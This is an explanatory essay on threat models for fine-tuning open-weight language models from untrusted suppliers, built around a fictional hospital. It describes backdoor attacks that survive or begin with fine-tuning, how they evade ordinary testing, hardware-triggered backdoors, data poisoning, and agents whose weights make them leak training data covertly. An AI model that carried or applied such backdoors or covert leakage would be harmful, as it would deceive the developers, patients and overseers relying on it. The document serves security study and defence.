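# Fine-tuning as a Trusted Step in Machine Learning: Threat Models When the Model Supplier Is Untrusted

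## What is fine-tuning, and what does it mean to trust it?

Fine-tuning means training an existing machine-learning model further on a smaller dataset to fit it to a task. Few organisations can afford to train a large language model from scratch, so most fine-tune one that someone else has published, using their own examples. The supplier is whoever produces or distributes the published model. The developer downloads it, fine-tunes it and uses the result. The base model is the model the developer starts from, even if the supplier has already trained it to follow instructions. An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers inside the model, anyone can download and alter.

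Suppose a hospital's doctors are behind on their messages. *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages* (Liu, McCoy et al., 2024) cites figures that a primary care physician typically spends an hour and a half a day on about 150 inbox items. The hospital downloads an open-weight model, collects past patient questions and the staff's replies, and fine-tunes the model on them in its own server room. After some testing, it connects the model to the patient portal, where the model drafts replies for clinicians to correct.

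This hospital is fictional, but real institutions follow the same procedure. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA-65B on 499,286 pairs of patient messages and replies, which took five days on four data-centre graphics processors. More recently, *KMed-31B Technical Report* (KMed Team, NAVER, 2026) describes a model built from Google's open-weight Gemma-4-31B-IT for institutions that may not send patient data off-site. Privacy is the usual motive, but quality can be another. In *Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support*, Zhang, Guo and Gong (2026) found that small fine-tuned open models beat two commercial models from 2025 at triage and at choosing a specialist, although the small models still had difficulty with diagnosis.

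### How training changes a model

Most of what the hospital downloads is a list of numbers called weights, about 31 billion of them for a model like Gemma-4-31B-IT. The weights determine how the model turns the text so far into a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The supplier produced these weights by pretraining, which means running the model over an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and adjusting the weights to improve its predictions of the next token.

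The measure of how bad those predictions are is the loss. For a text of *T* tokens it is the average

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where θ stands for all the weights together and *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token that got a probability of 0.25 adds 1.39 to the sum, one that got 0.5 adds 0.69, and one that got a probability of 1 adds nothing.

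Training lowers the loss in small steps. Each weight has a slope, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone went up a little. The list of all the slopes is the gradient, ∇*L*(θ), and one step of training moves every weight against its slope:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}}).$$

The person running the training picks the learning rate η, which is a small number. With η = 0.001, a weight of 0.800 whose slope is 2 becomes 0.798. The Vanderbilt team used a rate of 0.0003. Hou, Bert and colleagues used 0.00001 when they trained a model at Erlangen University Hospital to write physicians' letters (*Fine-tuning a local LLaMA-3 large language model*, 2025). Both teams used a refinement of the rule, AdamW, which rescales each weight's step according to its past gradients.

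This rule applies to both the supplier's original training and fine-tuning. The hospital runs the same kind of step on its own texts, starting from the supplier's numbers instead of from random ones as the supplier did.

### The main methods

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example answers. The hospital gives the model a patient's question followed by a clinician's reply, and typically computes the loss only on the reply, because it wants the model to write replies, not questions.

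Preference tuning trains a language model on judgements instead of example answers. Someone reads two drafts and marks the better one. In the classic recipe, a second model learns to predict these judgements, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, uses this recipe to illustrate how suppliers train language models. A newer shortcut, direct preference optimisation, omits the second model and trains the language model directly to make the preferred draft more probable relative to the other.

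Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on rewards for its own attempts. The second half of that classic recipe is an example. In a common version called GRPO, the model writes several answers to one question, and a program or another model scores them. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. Developers often apply these methods in sequence. For example, KMed's consultation specialist went through SFT on 50,000 examples and then two rounds of RL, on 10,000 and 2,000 prompts.

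How many weights may move is a separate choice. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the supplier's weights alone and trains a small added set. If *W*₀ is one of the model's large tables of weights, with *d* rows and *k* columns, LoRA replaces it by

$$W_1 = W_0 + BA,$$

where *B* has *d* rows and only *r* columns, *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, and training touches only *B* and *A*. For a square table 4,096 numbers wide and the *r* of 32 that Hou and colleagues chose, *B* and *A* together hold 262,144 numbers against nearly 16.8 million in *W*₀, or 1.6 per cent. With a memory-saving variant of LoRA, two 48 GB graphics cards were enough to train their letter-writer in about 58 hours. It also means that the supplier's original table sits, unaltered, inside the finished model.

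*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts all of these as fine-tuning, arguing that the security risks come from updating the weights and not from any particular training objective.

### A small movement from somebody else's starting point

Suppose the hospital takes *K* plain gradient steps. Adding them up gives

$$\theta_K = \theta_0 - \eta\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\nabla L(\theta_k).$$

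The hospital chose the learning rate, the number of steps and the data inside *L*, but the supplier chose θ₀, the starting parameters to which fine-tuning adds corrections. θ₀ also affects the corrections themselves, because the slope of the loss depends on the current parameter values. Two hospitals with the same data and settings but different base models would therefore compute different corrections and add them to different starting values.

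Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compares separate SFT and RL runs on two open models, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using equal amounts of data and equal numbers of steps. It divides the total movement of the weights by the combined size of the weights before and after training, which gives 0.0035 and 0.0094 for SFT and about 0.0014 for RL on both models. The denominator counts the weights roughly twice, so the average weight moved by about 0.7 to 1.9 per cent of the average weight's size under SFT and 0.3 per cent under RL. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports relative changes of about 0.001 for RL with full fine-tuning and 0.00015 for RL with LoRA, but the two runs used models of different sizes, so LoRA may not account for the whole difference.

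Fine-tuning can make small changes to nearly all of a model's weights, and too much of it can change some weights a lot. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports that roughly 98 per cent of the weights changed in every fine-tuned variant of Qwen3-14B it covers. In the experiments in *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026), a moderate amount of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) shifted the weights of a 4-billion-parameter model only modestly, while an excessive amount moved a small subset of them far from their starting values.

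A small change in the weights can still produce a large change in behaviour. In *Sparse but Critical*, a base model scored about 8 per cent on a 2024 mathematics competition. Replacing 7.8 per cent of its tokens with tokens from an RL-trained version raised its accuracy above 44 per cent. However, where the two models' predictions clearly differed, more than 80 per cent of the trained model's top-ranked tokens were already among the base model's top three. This evidence suggests that RL mostly selects among options the supplier's model already ranked highly. SFT departed from those options more often.

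*PRISM* (2026) compares starting points more directly. The researchers ran RL on two versions of the same model, one of which had first gone through an extra stage of training. RL changed the weights of both versions by almost the same amount and in almost the same pattern, but the resulting models performed differently. The researchers suggest that the difference comes from where the updates landed among the possible weight settings. They describe this explanation only as consistent with the data, and the comparison does not support a stronger claim.

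A rough calculation shows how much stays in the supplier's hands. Let *f*(*x*; θ) be some feature of the model's response to a message *x*, such as the probability that it recommends a certain drug, and let Δ be the total movement during fine-tuning. If Δ is small enough, then

$$f(x;\theta_0+\Delta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\Delta.$$

The first term is the base model's original behavior. In the second term, the hospital's training produces the change in the weights, but the supplier's weights determine how sensitive the output is to that change. If *x* is unlike anything in the hospital's data, the loss contains no term for it, so any change in *f* at *x* is a side effect of training on other data. A hostile supplier, unlike an honest one, has a reason to shape this with the hospital's training in mind.

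### The vocabulary of attack

Security researchers start from a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they want, what they know and what they can access or change. For the hospital, the attacker of interest is the supplier. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes a typical case in which the developer controls the training scripts, data preparation and software framework, while the supplier wrote the model and, for some models, the code that the developer must run to load it. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who knows what kind of task the developer has in mind but never sees the developer's training data. This is a modest assumption, because anyone who publishes a medical model can guess that hospitals will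 train it on medical text.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that somebody has planted in a model and that appears only under a condition they chose, called the trigger. In the hospital's case, the trigger might be a phrase that no patient would write by accident. When a message contains it, the draft reply steers the patient towards one company's product; otherwise, the draft is as good as any other. Li and colleagues list other forms of trigger from the literature, including long templates, themes and even a change of language.

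The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which the attacker's intended behaviour appears. In the notation of Zhan and colleagues, with π for the model, δ for the trigger, *x*<sub>δ</sub> for an input that contains it and *a*\* for the intended behaviour,

$$\mathrm{ASR}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf{1}[\pi(x_\delta) = a^*]\big].$$

The bracket equals 1 when the behaviour appears and 0 when it does not, and the expectation averages over inputs. If 20 of 100 triggered messages produce the planted advice, the ASR is 20 per cent. The same average over messages *without* the trigger is the false triggering rate. A competent attacker keeps this rate near zero, so ordinary testing, which uses messages without the trigger, does not reveal the behaviour.

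Attackers also differ in what they can see. An attacker with white-box access can see a model's weights, while one with black-box access can only send it inputs and read its outputs. The NIST taxonomy uses "white-box" more narrowly, for an attacker who knows everything, including the training data, and calls partial knowledge "grey-box". The hospital's supplier doesn't fit neatly into one category because its access changes over time. It knows the base model completely, but once the hospital has fine-tuned its copy and put it behind a patient portal, the supplier may only be able to type questions and read the answers, as any patient can.

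### The four beliefs

Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) write in *Watch Your Steps* that fine-tuning is generally seen as "a controlled and secure process". They dispute this with a model that shows its planted behaviour only after a developer has fine-tuned it. The prevailing view, the trust assumption, is easier to examine as four beliefs, because each could be false while the others are true.

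The most basic is that behaviour changes only as the data direct. The developer picked the dataset, so the developer picked the change. From this the hospital would conclude that it can vouch for the fine-tuning by vouching for the messages: if staff have read a good sample and found nothing improper, nothing improper can come of training on them. (Even the data may be less home-grown than this suggests. Another organisation's model, Kimi-K3, wrote the 50,000 example answers in KMed-31B's SFT stage.)

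A second belief is that unwanted behaviour already in the model when the hospital downloads it will fade with fine-tuning. Some research supports this. Zhan and colleagues cite several studies of clean fine-tuning, meaning fine-tuning on data that no attacker has touched, as a lightweight remedy for backdoors. The hospital would conclude that it need not inspect the download too closely, since half a million ordinary exchanges between patients and staff will overwrite anything harmful. This conflicts with the belief that only the data direct the change. The trigger never occurs in the hospital's messages, so on a strict reading of that belief, fine-tuning should leave the planted behaviour exactly as it was. To hold both beliefs, one has to suppose that lessons from ordinary messages carry over to triggered ones, which may be true but has to be tested by experiment.

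Hospitals state their confidence in local training most plainly when they discuss privacy. Hou and colleagues write that it "eliminates the risk for data sharing", and they left the private details of patients and physicians in the 14,479 letters they trained on. *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026), a study of radiology reports, likewise lists among the advantages of on-premises deployment that health information "never leaves the institution". A hospital that accepts this view would conclude that it can skip removing names, a step the Vanderbilt team did not skip. Local training does avoid transferring records to an outside company, but it does not determine what the weights retain of those records or who can extract it later. Vassilev and colleagues note that people who interact with a finished model may be able to extract information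 about its training data even when the training itself was confidential. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026), which describes a self-hosted system for more than 10,000 employees of University Hospital Bonn, also cautions that local hosting alone does not rule out leakage through faulty software, misconfiguration or a compromised supplier.

The remaining belief is that the base model's safety test results still hold after fine-tuning. Suppliers publish results such as how often a model refuses dangerous requests, and a hospital with this belief would file them as evidence about its own system. But those results were measured on θ₀, not on the θ<sub>K</sub> that patients will interact with. Any safety lost during fine-tuning is missing only from the deployed model, so the developer is usually best placed to measure the loss, as *SafeTune*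 (2026) points out. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that safety fell in several medically fine-tuned models and rose in another, and calls for safety evaluation to be a mandatory step in developing such models.

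## How did fine-tuning come to be treated as safe?

Developers reused other people's models for several years before security researchers asked how a hostile supplier could exploit the practice. Of the four beliefs, researchers have defended only the one about fading with experiments over a sustained period, and the early results were mixed. The other beliefs arose mostly from the practice of reusing models, which saved people a great deal of time and money.

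### Pretrained image networks

Around 2012, neural networks began to win competitions in recognising objects in photographs, but they learned from more than a million labelled pictures. Most people with a recognition problem had far fewer. To work with smaller collections, Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013), in *DeCAF*, trained one network on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, then froze its weights and ran new pictures through it. They used the activity in its later layers as a description of each picture and trained a simple classifier on those descriptions. With 30 training pictures per category on a standard test called Caltech-101, the method got 86.9 per cent right, compared with 84.3 per cent for the best earlier method and 65.5 per cent for a small network trained without ImageNet.

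Donahue and colleagues released the weights so that nobody else would have to train a network of that size. They compared the trained model to the knowledge a person has from earlier visual experience. The comparison is fair for learning but misleading for security, because whoever made a downloaded model may have purposes of their own.

The following year, *CNN Features off-the-shelf* (2014) concluded that networks of this kind had become "the primary candidate in essentially any visual recognition task". *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification* (Howard and Ruder, 2018) reported that by then developers rarely trained applied vision models from scratch.

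The belief that fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour only in the ways the training data specify fits this way of working. If the supplier's weights stay frozen, only the classifier on top learns, and only from the developer's examples. Nobody seems to have argued for the belief explicitly. It described fairly accurately what changed, but it left out the supplier's weights, which made up much more of the model and stayed the same.

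### BadNets

The best-known early warning was *BadNets*, by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) of New York University. They considered one customer who pays an outside firm to train a network and another who downloads a trained network and adapts it. For the second customer, they asked whether a backdoor in a US traffic-sign detector would survive retraining on Swedish signs.

As the attacker, they added copies of the US training pictures, each with a small sticker on the sign, and labelled them wrongly. The resulting network got 86.4 per cent of ordinary US signs right, compared with 90 per cent for a network trained only on clean pictures, but only 1.3 per cent of signs with the sticker. As the customer, they then widened the network's output from three classes of sign to five and retrained its last three layers from scratch on clean Swedish pictures. The earlier layers, which pick out shapes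 and colours, stayed frozen, as was common practice at the time. The table gives the accuracy of the Swedish networks in per cent.

| Starting network | Clean signs | Signs with sticker | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 72.7 | 70.2 | 2.5 |
| Backdoored | 74.9 | 61.6 | 13.3 |
| Backdoored, strengthened 20 times | 68.3 | 45.1 | 23.2 |
| Backdoored, strengthened 100 times | 59.4 | 30.8 | 28.6 |

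The customer would have had no reason to suspect the ordinary backdoored network, which did slightly better on clean signs than the network without a backdoor. The paper's abstract reports a larger effect, an average drop in accuracy of 25 per cent, but that figure comes from a strengthened version of the backdoor. Gu and colleagues had found three groups of neurons that fired only when the sticker was present, and they multiplied the weights feeding into them. At a factor of 20, accuracy on signs with the sticker was 25.1 points lower than the accuracy of the network without a backdoor on the same signs. Accuracy on clean signs also fell, which a careful customer might have noticed.

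This experiment is limited evidence that backdoors survive fine-tuning. The neurons that detected the sticker were in layers the customer never retrained, so the result doesn't show whether fine-tuning all the weights would have removed them. After fine-tuning, the backdoor also only lowered accuracy, rather than producing an answer the attacker chose. Those neurons had never fired while the new final layers were being trained, so the layers had presumably learned nothing about them and received something like a burst of noise. On warning signs, the sticker lowered even the honest network's accuracy by 17.3 points, compared with 22.6 for the backdoored one. Still, the customer's data were clean, and the finished network misbehaved in a way those data had not trained it to.

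Gu and colleagues also looked at how people obtained models. The most popular source, the Caffe Model Zoo, listed 39 models at the time. For 22 of them, they found no hash, a short fingerprint that lets a user check that a downloaded file is the one described in the listing. Another model's hash did not match its file, and none of the 24 comments under it mentioned the mismatch. Gu and colleagues recommended trusted sources and digital signatures. A signature identifies the sender and shows that nobody altered the file on the way, so it helps only if the sender is honest.

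A blog review that October, also titled *BadNets* (2017), discussed the warning and described downloading and adapting a model as the more likely route of attack.

### Language models and forgetting

The habit reached language models a little later. Howard and Ruder explained that earlier attempts to fine-tune them had mostly worked poorly because the models overfitted small datasets and lost what they had learned. Their method, ULMFiT, started with a model trained on 28,595 Wikipedia articles, trained it further on text from the target field, and then trained it to classify text. With 100 labelled film reviews, the resulting model matched one trained from scratch on ten times as many. With further training on 50,000 unlabelled reviews, it matched one trained from scratch on a hundred times as many labelled reviews.

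Larger pretrained models such as BERT and GPT-2 soon made this routine. *BadPre* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2021) describes developers downloading such a model, adding a small output network and training for a few epochs, or passes through the data. It also warns that the shared starting model is a "single point of failure" for everything built on it. By 2024 the public repository Hugging Face held more than 500,000 models, and anyone with a registered account could add another (Wen, Marchyok and colleagues, 2024, *Privacy Backdoors*).

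The idea that unwanted behaviour fades during fine-tuning probably comes largely from catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task destroys abilities the model had before. If fine-tuning can erase useful knowledge, it seems natural to expect it to erase a backdoor too.

But Howard and Ruder saw forgetting as a fault, and much of their paper is about preventing it. They gave each layer a learning rate 2.6 times smaller than the layer above. They raised the overall rate briefly and then lowered it slowly, and they unfroze the layers one at a time, starting from the top. *FinBERT* (2019), which adapted a language model to judge the sentiment of financial text, tested the same techniques. The model began to overfit after its first epoch without them, but was much more stable with all three.

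These techniques protect whatever the supplier's layers contain, whether knowledge of English or something planted. As developers got better at fine-tuning, they therefore preserved more of the supplier's model. LoRA goes further by leaving the supplier's weights unchanged. There was good evidence that models forget, but it came from fine-tuning that had gone wrong and concerned general abilities rather than rare behaviours tied to a trigger.

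### Clean fine-tuning as a cure

Two of the three BadNets researchers turned to defence the next year. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) reproduced three published backdoors in models that recognise faces, spoken digits and traffic signs. They tried to remove each backdoor by fine-tuning on clean data alone, and then by pruning the model (deleting the neurons least active on clean inputs) before fine-tuning. The attack success rates, in per cent, were as follows.

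| Task | No defence | Clean fine-tuning | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Spoken digits | 77 | 43.5 | 2 |
| Traffic signs | 99.1 | 92.1 | 28.8 |

(The traffic-sign figures are not quite comparable with the others, because any wrong answer counted as a success for the attacker.)

So one of the founding papers on fine-tuning as a cure found that fine-tuning alone was unreliable. Its explanation starts from how a typical neuron in these networks works. The neuron takes inputs *x*, computes *a* = max(0, *w*·*x* + *b*) and passes *a* on. The slope of the loss for its weights *w* is

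$$\nabla_w L = \begin{cases}\dfrac{\partial L}{\partial a}\,x & \text{if } w\cdot x+b>0,\\[4pt] 0 & \text{if } w\cdot x+b<0.\end{cases}$$

A neuron that responds only to the trigger is inactive on every clean input. Its gradient is then zero at every step, so plain gradient descent leaves its weights as the supplier set them. Pruning works because it removes these inactive neurons.

This explanation cannot be complete, because it implies that the face backdoor should have survived clean fine-tuning, and that backdoor vanished. Liu and colleagues also built an attack that used the same neurons for normal and backdoor behaviour, so that clean data would activate them. Fine-tuning should have been more effective against this version. It was for traffic signs, where it cut the attack's success rate to 41.9 per cent, but for spoken digits the rate after fine-tuning was 52 per cent, higher than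 with the original attack.

They acknowledged a deeper limit. Fine-tuning, they wrote, is ordinary training continued from a starting point that the attacker has chosen, and they could not rule out a starting point whose backdoor survives. Nothing in their experiments removes the supplier's control over θ₀.

In *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, Sha, He and colleagues (2022) made probably the clearest case for trusting fine-tuning. They noticed that researchers who designed attacks on pretrained image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of features, generally assumed that users would freeze the encoder. One such attack succeeded 99.8 per cent of the time with the encoder frozen, but only 12.7 per cent after one epoch of retraining all the weights, close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing among ten classes. Sha, He and colleagues called this removal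 "zero-cost" because users fine-tune anyway.

Sha and colleagues' other results support a narrower claim. When they adapted a complete backdoored classifier to a new task, 100 epochs of ordinary fine-tuning reduced one attack's success rate from 94.5 to 22.1 per cent. When the task stayed the same, another attack still worked 97.8 per cent of the time after 100 epochs. Small learning rates left the backdoor in place, while a rate of 0.1 removed it within one epoch but damaged accuracy. They therefore devised "super-fine-tuning", a schedule that moves between large and small rates, which cut the second attack's success rate to about 8 per cent. A developer who wants to preserve a language model's abilities has reason to avoid large learning rates, so the results for ordinary fine-tuning better indicate what an unsuspecting developer would get.

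Other details also count against reading Sha and colleagues' title literally. All the models were image classifiers, and the attack behind the headline result had not been designed to survive retraining of every weight. Sha and colleagues themselves called for stronger attacks. They also found that a cleaned model could relearn its backdoor within two epochs, while a model that had never been backdoored needed seven, so part of the backdoor had apparently remained.

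*Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) and *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) both report less favourable results for ordinary fine-tuning in later tests on images. Researchers are still looking for ways to remove backdoors from language models through further training. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) found that training in a second, known backdoor erased about 56 per cent of the original ones.

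### Where researchers looked for the attacker

As language models spread, surveys began to group their dangers by stage of development. *Unique Security and Privacy Threats of Large Language Model* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) lists two kinds of attacker at the fine-tuning stage: people who slip poisoned examples into the developer's data, and outside firms hired to do the training. A hospital that writes its own examples and trains on its own computers might therefore conclude that it has no attacker to worry about.

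Wang and colleagues discuss the hostile supplier under pre-training, along with users who extract training data from a published model. They suggest "robust fine-tuning" as one defence against a poisoned download. The arrangement is sensible for a survey, but it means that a developer who turns to the part on fine-tuning will read mainly about bad data and bad contractors, and will find fine-tuning described elsewhere as a remedy.

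Even researchers who distrusted the supplier could trust the fine-tuning data. Wen and colleagues, who study hostile base models, did not assume that the attacker could tamper with the fine-tuning set, reasoning that developers usually curate it well and would probably catch mislabelled examples. That may be right, and it makes inspecting the data look like the main task.

The repositories had a more pressing problem, which was that older model file formats could carry code that ran when someone loaded the file, so a download could take over a computer like any other malicious program. Newer formats such as safetensors store the weights without executable code, and Wen and colleagues credit such changes with reducing the older risks of unverified downloads. But a backdoor lies in the weights themselves, so a file that is safe to open can still contain a backdoored model. Developers usually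 do not inspect the weights and in general cannot verify them.

### Local training as a privacy boundary

The belief that local training keeps data private seems to come more from data-protection practice than from security research. Rules about medical records mostly govern who receives them, and local training is a good way to control that. People came to treat it as a general assurance of privacy, though no one had shown that they should.

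One security result also suggested that fine-tuning was safe. Sha and colleagues tested whether an outsider could tell which pictures a model had trained on. The outsider guessed correctly 61.8 per cent of the time before super-fine-tuning and 56.9 per cent afterwards, where chance is 50 per cent. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning had almost no negative effect on privacy leakage. But the fine-tuning data were a clean copy of the original training data, and the attacker who made the model had designed it to misclassify pictures, not to leak data. The test therefore has little bearing on a hospital that adds new private records to a model from a hostile supplier.

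There were also reasons to doubt that fine-tuning was safe. In federated learning, many users train a shared model on their own devices and send back only the changes to its weights. Wen and colleagues cite work from 2020 and 2021 in which the server reconstructed users' pictures from those changes. Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, cite a 2017 demonstration that tampered training code can make a model reveal its training data. In these cases, however, the attacker either saw the updates or wrote the code. A supplier who hands over a file of weights and has no further involvement can do neither, so it was reasonable to think the supplier could not obtain the hospital's data.

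Still, hardly anyone had checked whether fine-tuning was safe. According to Feng and Tramèr, earlier research on hostile suppliers had concentrated on the model's behavior and "overlooked" the threat to the fine-tuning data. They also say that practitioners often chose weak settings for differential privacy, a way of training that adds noise to limit how much any one record can affect the model, because they thought its mathematical guarantee assumed unrealistically strong attackers. Feng and Tramèr argue that this optimism is unsafe when the developer cannot trust the base model. Wang and colleagues don't discuss privacy in fine-tuning separately and refer the reader to their discussion of other stages.

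### Published test results

The early history does not support the belief that a base model's safety results still hold after fine-tuning. The DeCAF network misclassified 42.9 per cent of the images in ImageNet's validation set, and Donahue and colleagues measured accuracy again on each new task rather than relying on that figure. Howard and Ruder later did the same on six text datasets.

A more likely source is the custom of accepting a downloaded model because it scores well. Gu and colleagues assume this custom in their threat model, where the customer checks the network's accuracy on held-out examples and uses it if the score is high enough. In their experiments with handwritten digits, the backdoored networks' error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of the network without a backdoor, so they would have passed such a check. Testing the model as delivered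 could therefore miss a backdoor even when no fine-tuning was involved.

Image classifiers had no refusal behavior that fine-tuning could remove. When suppliers of language models began to publish safety results alongside measures of ability, developers could read both in the same way, but they were likely to recheck only ability after fine-tuning. For example, a hospital that fine-tunes a model to draft replies will test the replies, because it wanted to improve them, but nothing in that routine prompts it to test refusals again.

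## Who can attack a fine-tuning pipeline, and what changes when the supplier is the attacker?

Wang and colleagues place two attackers at the fine-tuning stage, data poisoners and hired trainers. Whoever made the base model or passed it on can also attack, as can customers who abuse a company's fine-tuning service. The table covers six attackers, and its "access afterwards" column lists what each can still reach after handing over the data or the model.

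| Attacker | Controls | Knows | Access afterwards | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoner of fine-tuning data | Some of the developer's examples | The subject, often not the base model | Questions to the finished model, if outsiders can use it | Plant a backdoor, weaken refusals or extract other people's records |
| Malicious customer of a fine-tuning service | The dataset they upload | Their own data, but not the weights | Full use of the result through the service | Get a capable model that no longer refuses |
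| Dishonest training service | Data, code, settings and finished weights | Everything | Any copies it kept | Plant a backdoor or keep the data |
| Hostile supplier | The base model and the files that come with it | The base model completely, the developer's plans by guesswork | Perhaps questions to the finished model | Plant behaviour that survives fine-tuning or begins with it, or steal the fine-tuning data |
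| Poisoner of an honest supplier's pretraining data | A tiny part of a huge body of text | Little about the supplier's training, nothing about the developer's | Questions to any model built on the result | Spread a backdoor through a popular model |
| Re-uploader of an altered copy | Everything in the copy | The original model completely | The repository, where they can change the files later | The same as the hostile supplier's, or ordinary malware |

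Most of these attackers have a place in the formula for *K* training steps, θ<sub>K</sub> = θ₀ − η∑∇*L*(θ<sub>k</sub>). Someone who poisons the fine-tuning data changes the loss *L*. If they write a share ε of the examples, the gradient is a mixture:

$$\nabla L = (1-\varepsilon)\,\nabla L_{\text{clean}} + \varepsilon\,\nabla L_{\text{poison}}.$$

With 500 bad messages among the hospital's half a million, ε is 0.001. Even this small fraction could be harmful because the clean messages never contain the trigger, so training on them may do little to counteract what the model learns about it from the bad ones.

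An attacker can poison fine-tuning data while knowing little about the model. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), the attacker submits examples to a crowdsourced dataset and later queries the finished model like any other user. This attacker knows what the model is for but not which base model the developer picked. In *Osmosis Distillation* (2026), the attacker publishes a synthetic dataset that developers use to save training time. The attacker hides a second task in the dataset, which the model learns alongside the intended one.

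Some companies let customers fine-tune a model without seeing its weights. Li and colleagues describe an attacker who is a customer of such a service and can only upload data and observe the output. The attack undoes the company's safety work.

A firm that trains the model on the hospital's behalf controls everything in the formula and also receives the hospital's records. Wang and colleagues give the example of a trainer who makes a model answer misleadingly whenever a prompt names a certain celebrity. Someone who slips text into an honest supplier's pretraining data has much less control, because they can influence only θ₀, and only indirectly. However, suppliers collect too much text to audit all of it.

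An attacker can cause the same harm from more than one position in the pipeline. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how an attacker could use a poisoned dataset or a poisoned checkpoint (a saved copy of a model) to run code on a victim's machine through a coding agent, a model that acts by using software tools. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) adds another point of attack, the environment in which a developer records an agent's training examples.

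### The supplier moves first

A hostile supplier sets θ₀ before the developer has chosen anything, so it can pick starting weights for what they will turn into. Write *F*(θ₀; *D*, *h*) for the weights that result when a developer fine-tunes on data *D* with settings *h*. In general form, the supplier's problem is

$$\min_{\theta_0}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{(D,h)\sim Q}\big[\ell_{\text{attack}}\big(F(\theta_0;D,h)\big)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\ell_{\text{normal}}(\theta_0).$$

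Here *Q* is the supplier's guess at the data and settings developers will use. The loss ℓ<sub>attack</sub> is low when the planted behaviour appears in the *fine-tuned* model, and ℓ<sub>normal</sub> is low when the *released* model looks ordinary. λ sets the balance between the two losses.

The supplier can test whether the behaviour survives fine-tuning without having the hospital's records. It can fine-tune trial copies of its model on public medical questions, see which copies keep the behaviour, then adjust θ₀ and repeat as often as it likes. Gloaguen and colleagues simulated fine-tuning in this way when they built a model that misbehaves only after a developer has fine-tuned it. A supplier can also plant an ordinary backdoor without this testing and hope that it survives.

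The hospital cannot rehearse in return. It has θ₀ but doesn't know ℓ<sub>attack</sub>, so it doesn't know which behaviour to look for. It does have the advantage of moving second, because it may do something the supplier never tried. The Vanderbilt and Erlangen teams used learning rates that differed by a factor of 30, and a supplier who had rehearsed for one team might well have failed with the other.

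The supplier can achieve some goals without any contact after release. To promote a drug through a backdoor, for example, it only has to choose a trigger phrase that patients or staff will type anyway. *FloatDoor* (Eisenbarth, 2026) uses the hardware that runs the model as the trigger instead of a phrase. Different processors round and order their arithmetic differently, so the same model gives slightly different numbers on each. One small set of added weights amplifies that difference, and another ties it to the harmful behaviour. The attack worked on Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, across processors from Nvidia, Google, Amazon and Alibaba. A developer who tested such a model on one kind of machine and served it on another could find nothing wrong in testing and still deploy a model that writes exploitable code.

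Stealing the hospital's records is harder, because fine-tuning leaves traces of them in weights that the supplier never sees again. The supplier must either query the deployed model or have the model send the records out itself. A model that only drafts text for a clinician can't send them, but an agent with network access can. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes such an agent, whose weights make it leak data covertly without a further signal from the attacker.

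*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* assumes an honest base model, and notes that developers can lower the risk of a malicious supplier by getting models directly from trusted sources. This is sensible advice, because a large company whose name is on a backdoored model has far more to lose than an unknown data poisoner. But many developers download somebody else's copy. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original suppliers typically release full-precision weights, and that community members make most of the compressed copies people run. A trusted supplier can also be honest but wrong about its own model if someone has poisoned its pretraining data.

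### How much the attacker has to know

Published attacks on the base model mostly assume the same kind of control and differ mainly in what the attacker knows. Li and colleagues distinguish three kinds of knowledge, covering the task and data, the training settings, and the victim's defences. When the attacker is the supplier, the task and the data are better treated separately, because a supplier can usually guess the task easily but usually cannot get the data.

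Knowledge about the fine-tuning run is useful to the attacker to the extent that it helps them predict Δ, the total movement of the weights during fine-tuning. An attacker who knew the data and settings exactly could compute Δ before release and choose θ₀ to suit it. An attacker who knows only that the developer will train on medical messages can estimate the general direction of Δ from similar messages. An attacker who knows nothing has to find a θ₀ that works for almost any Δ.

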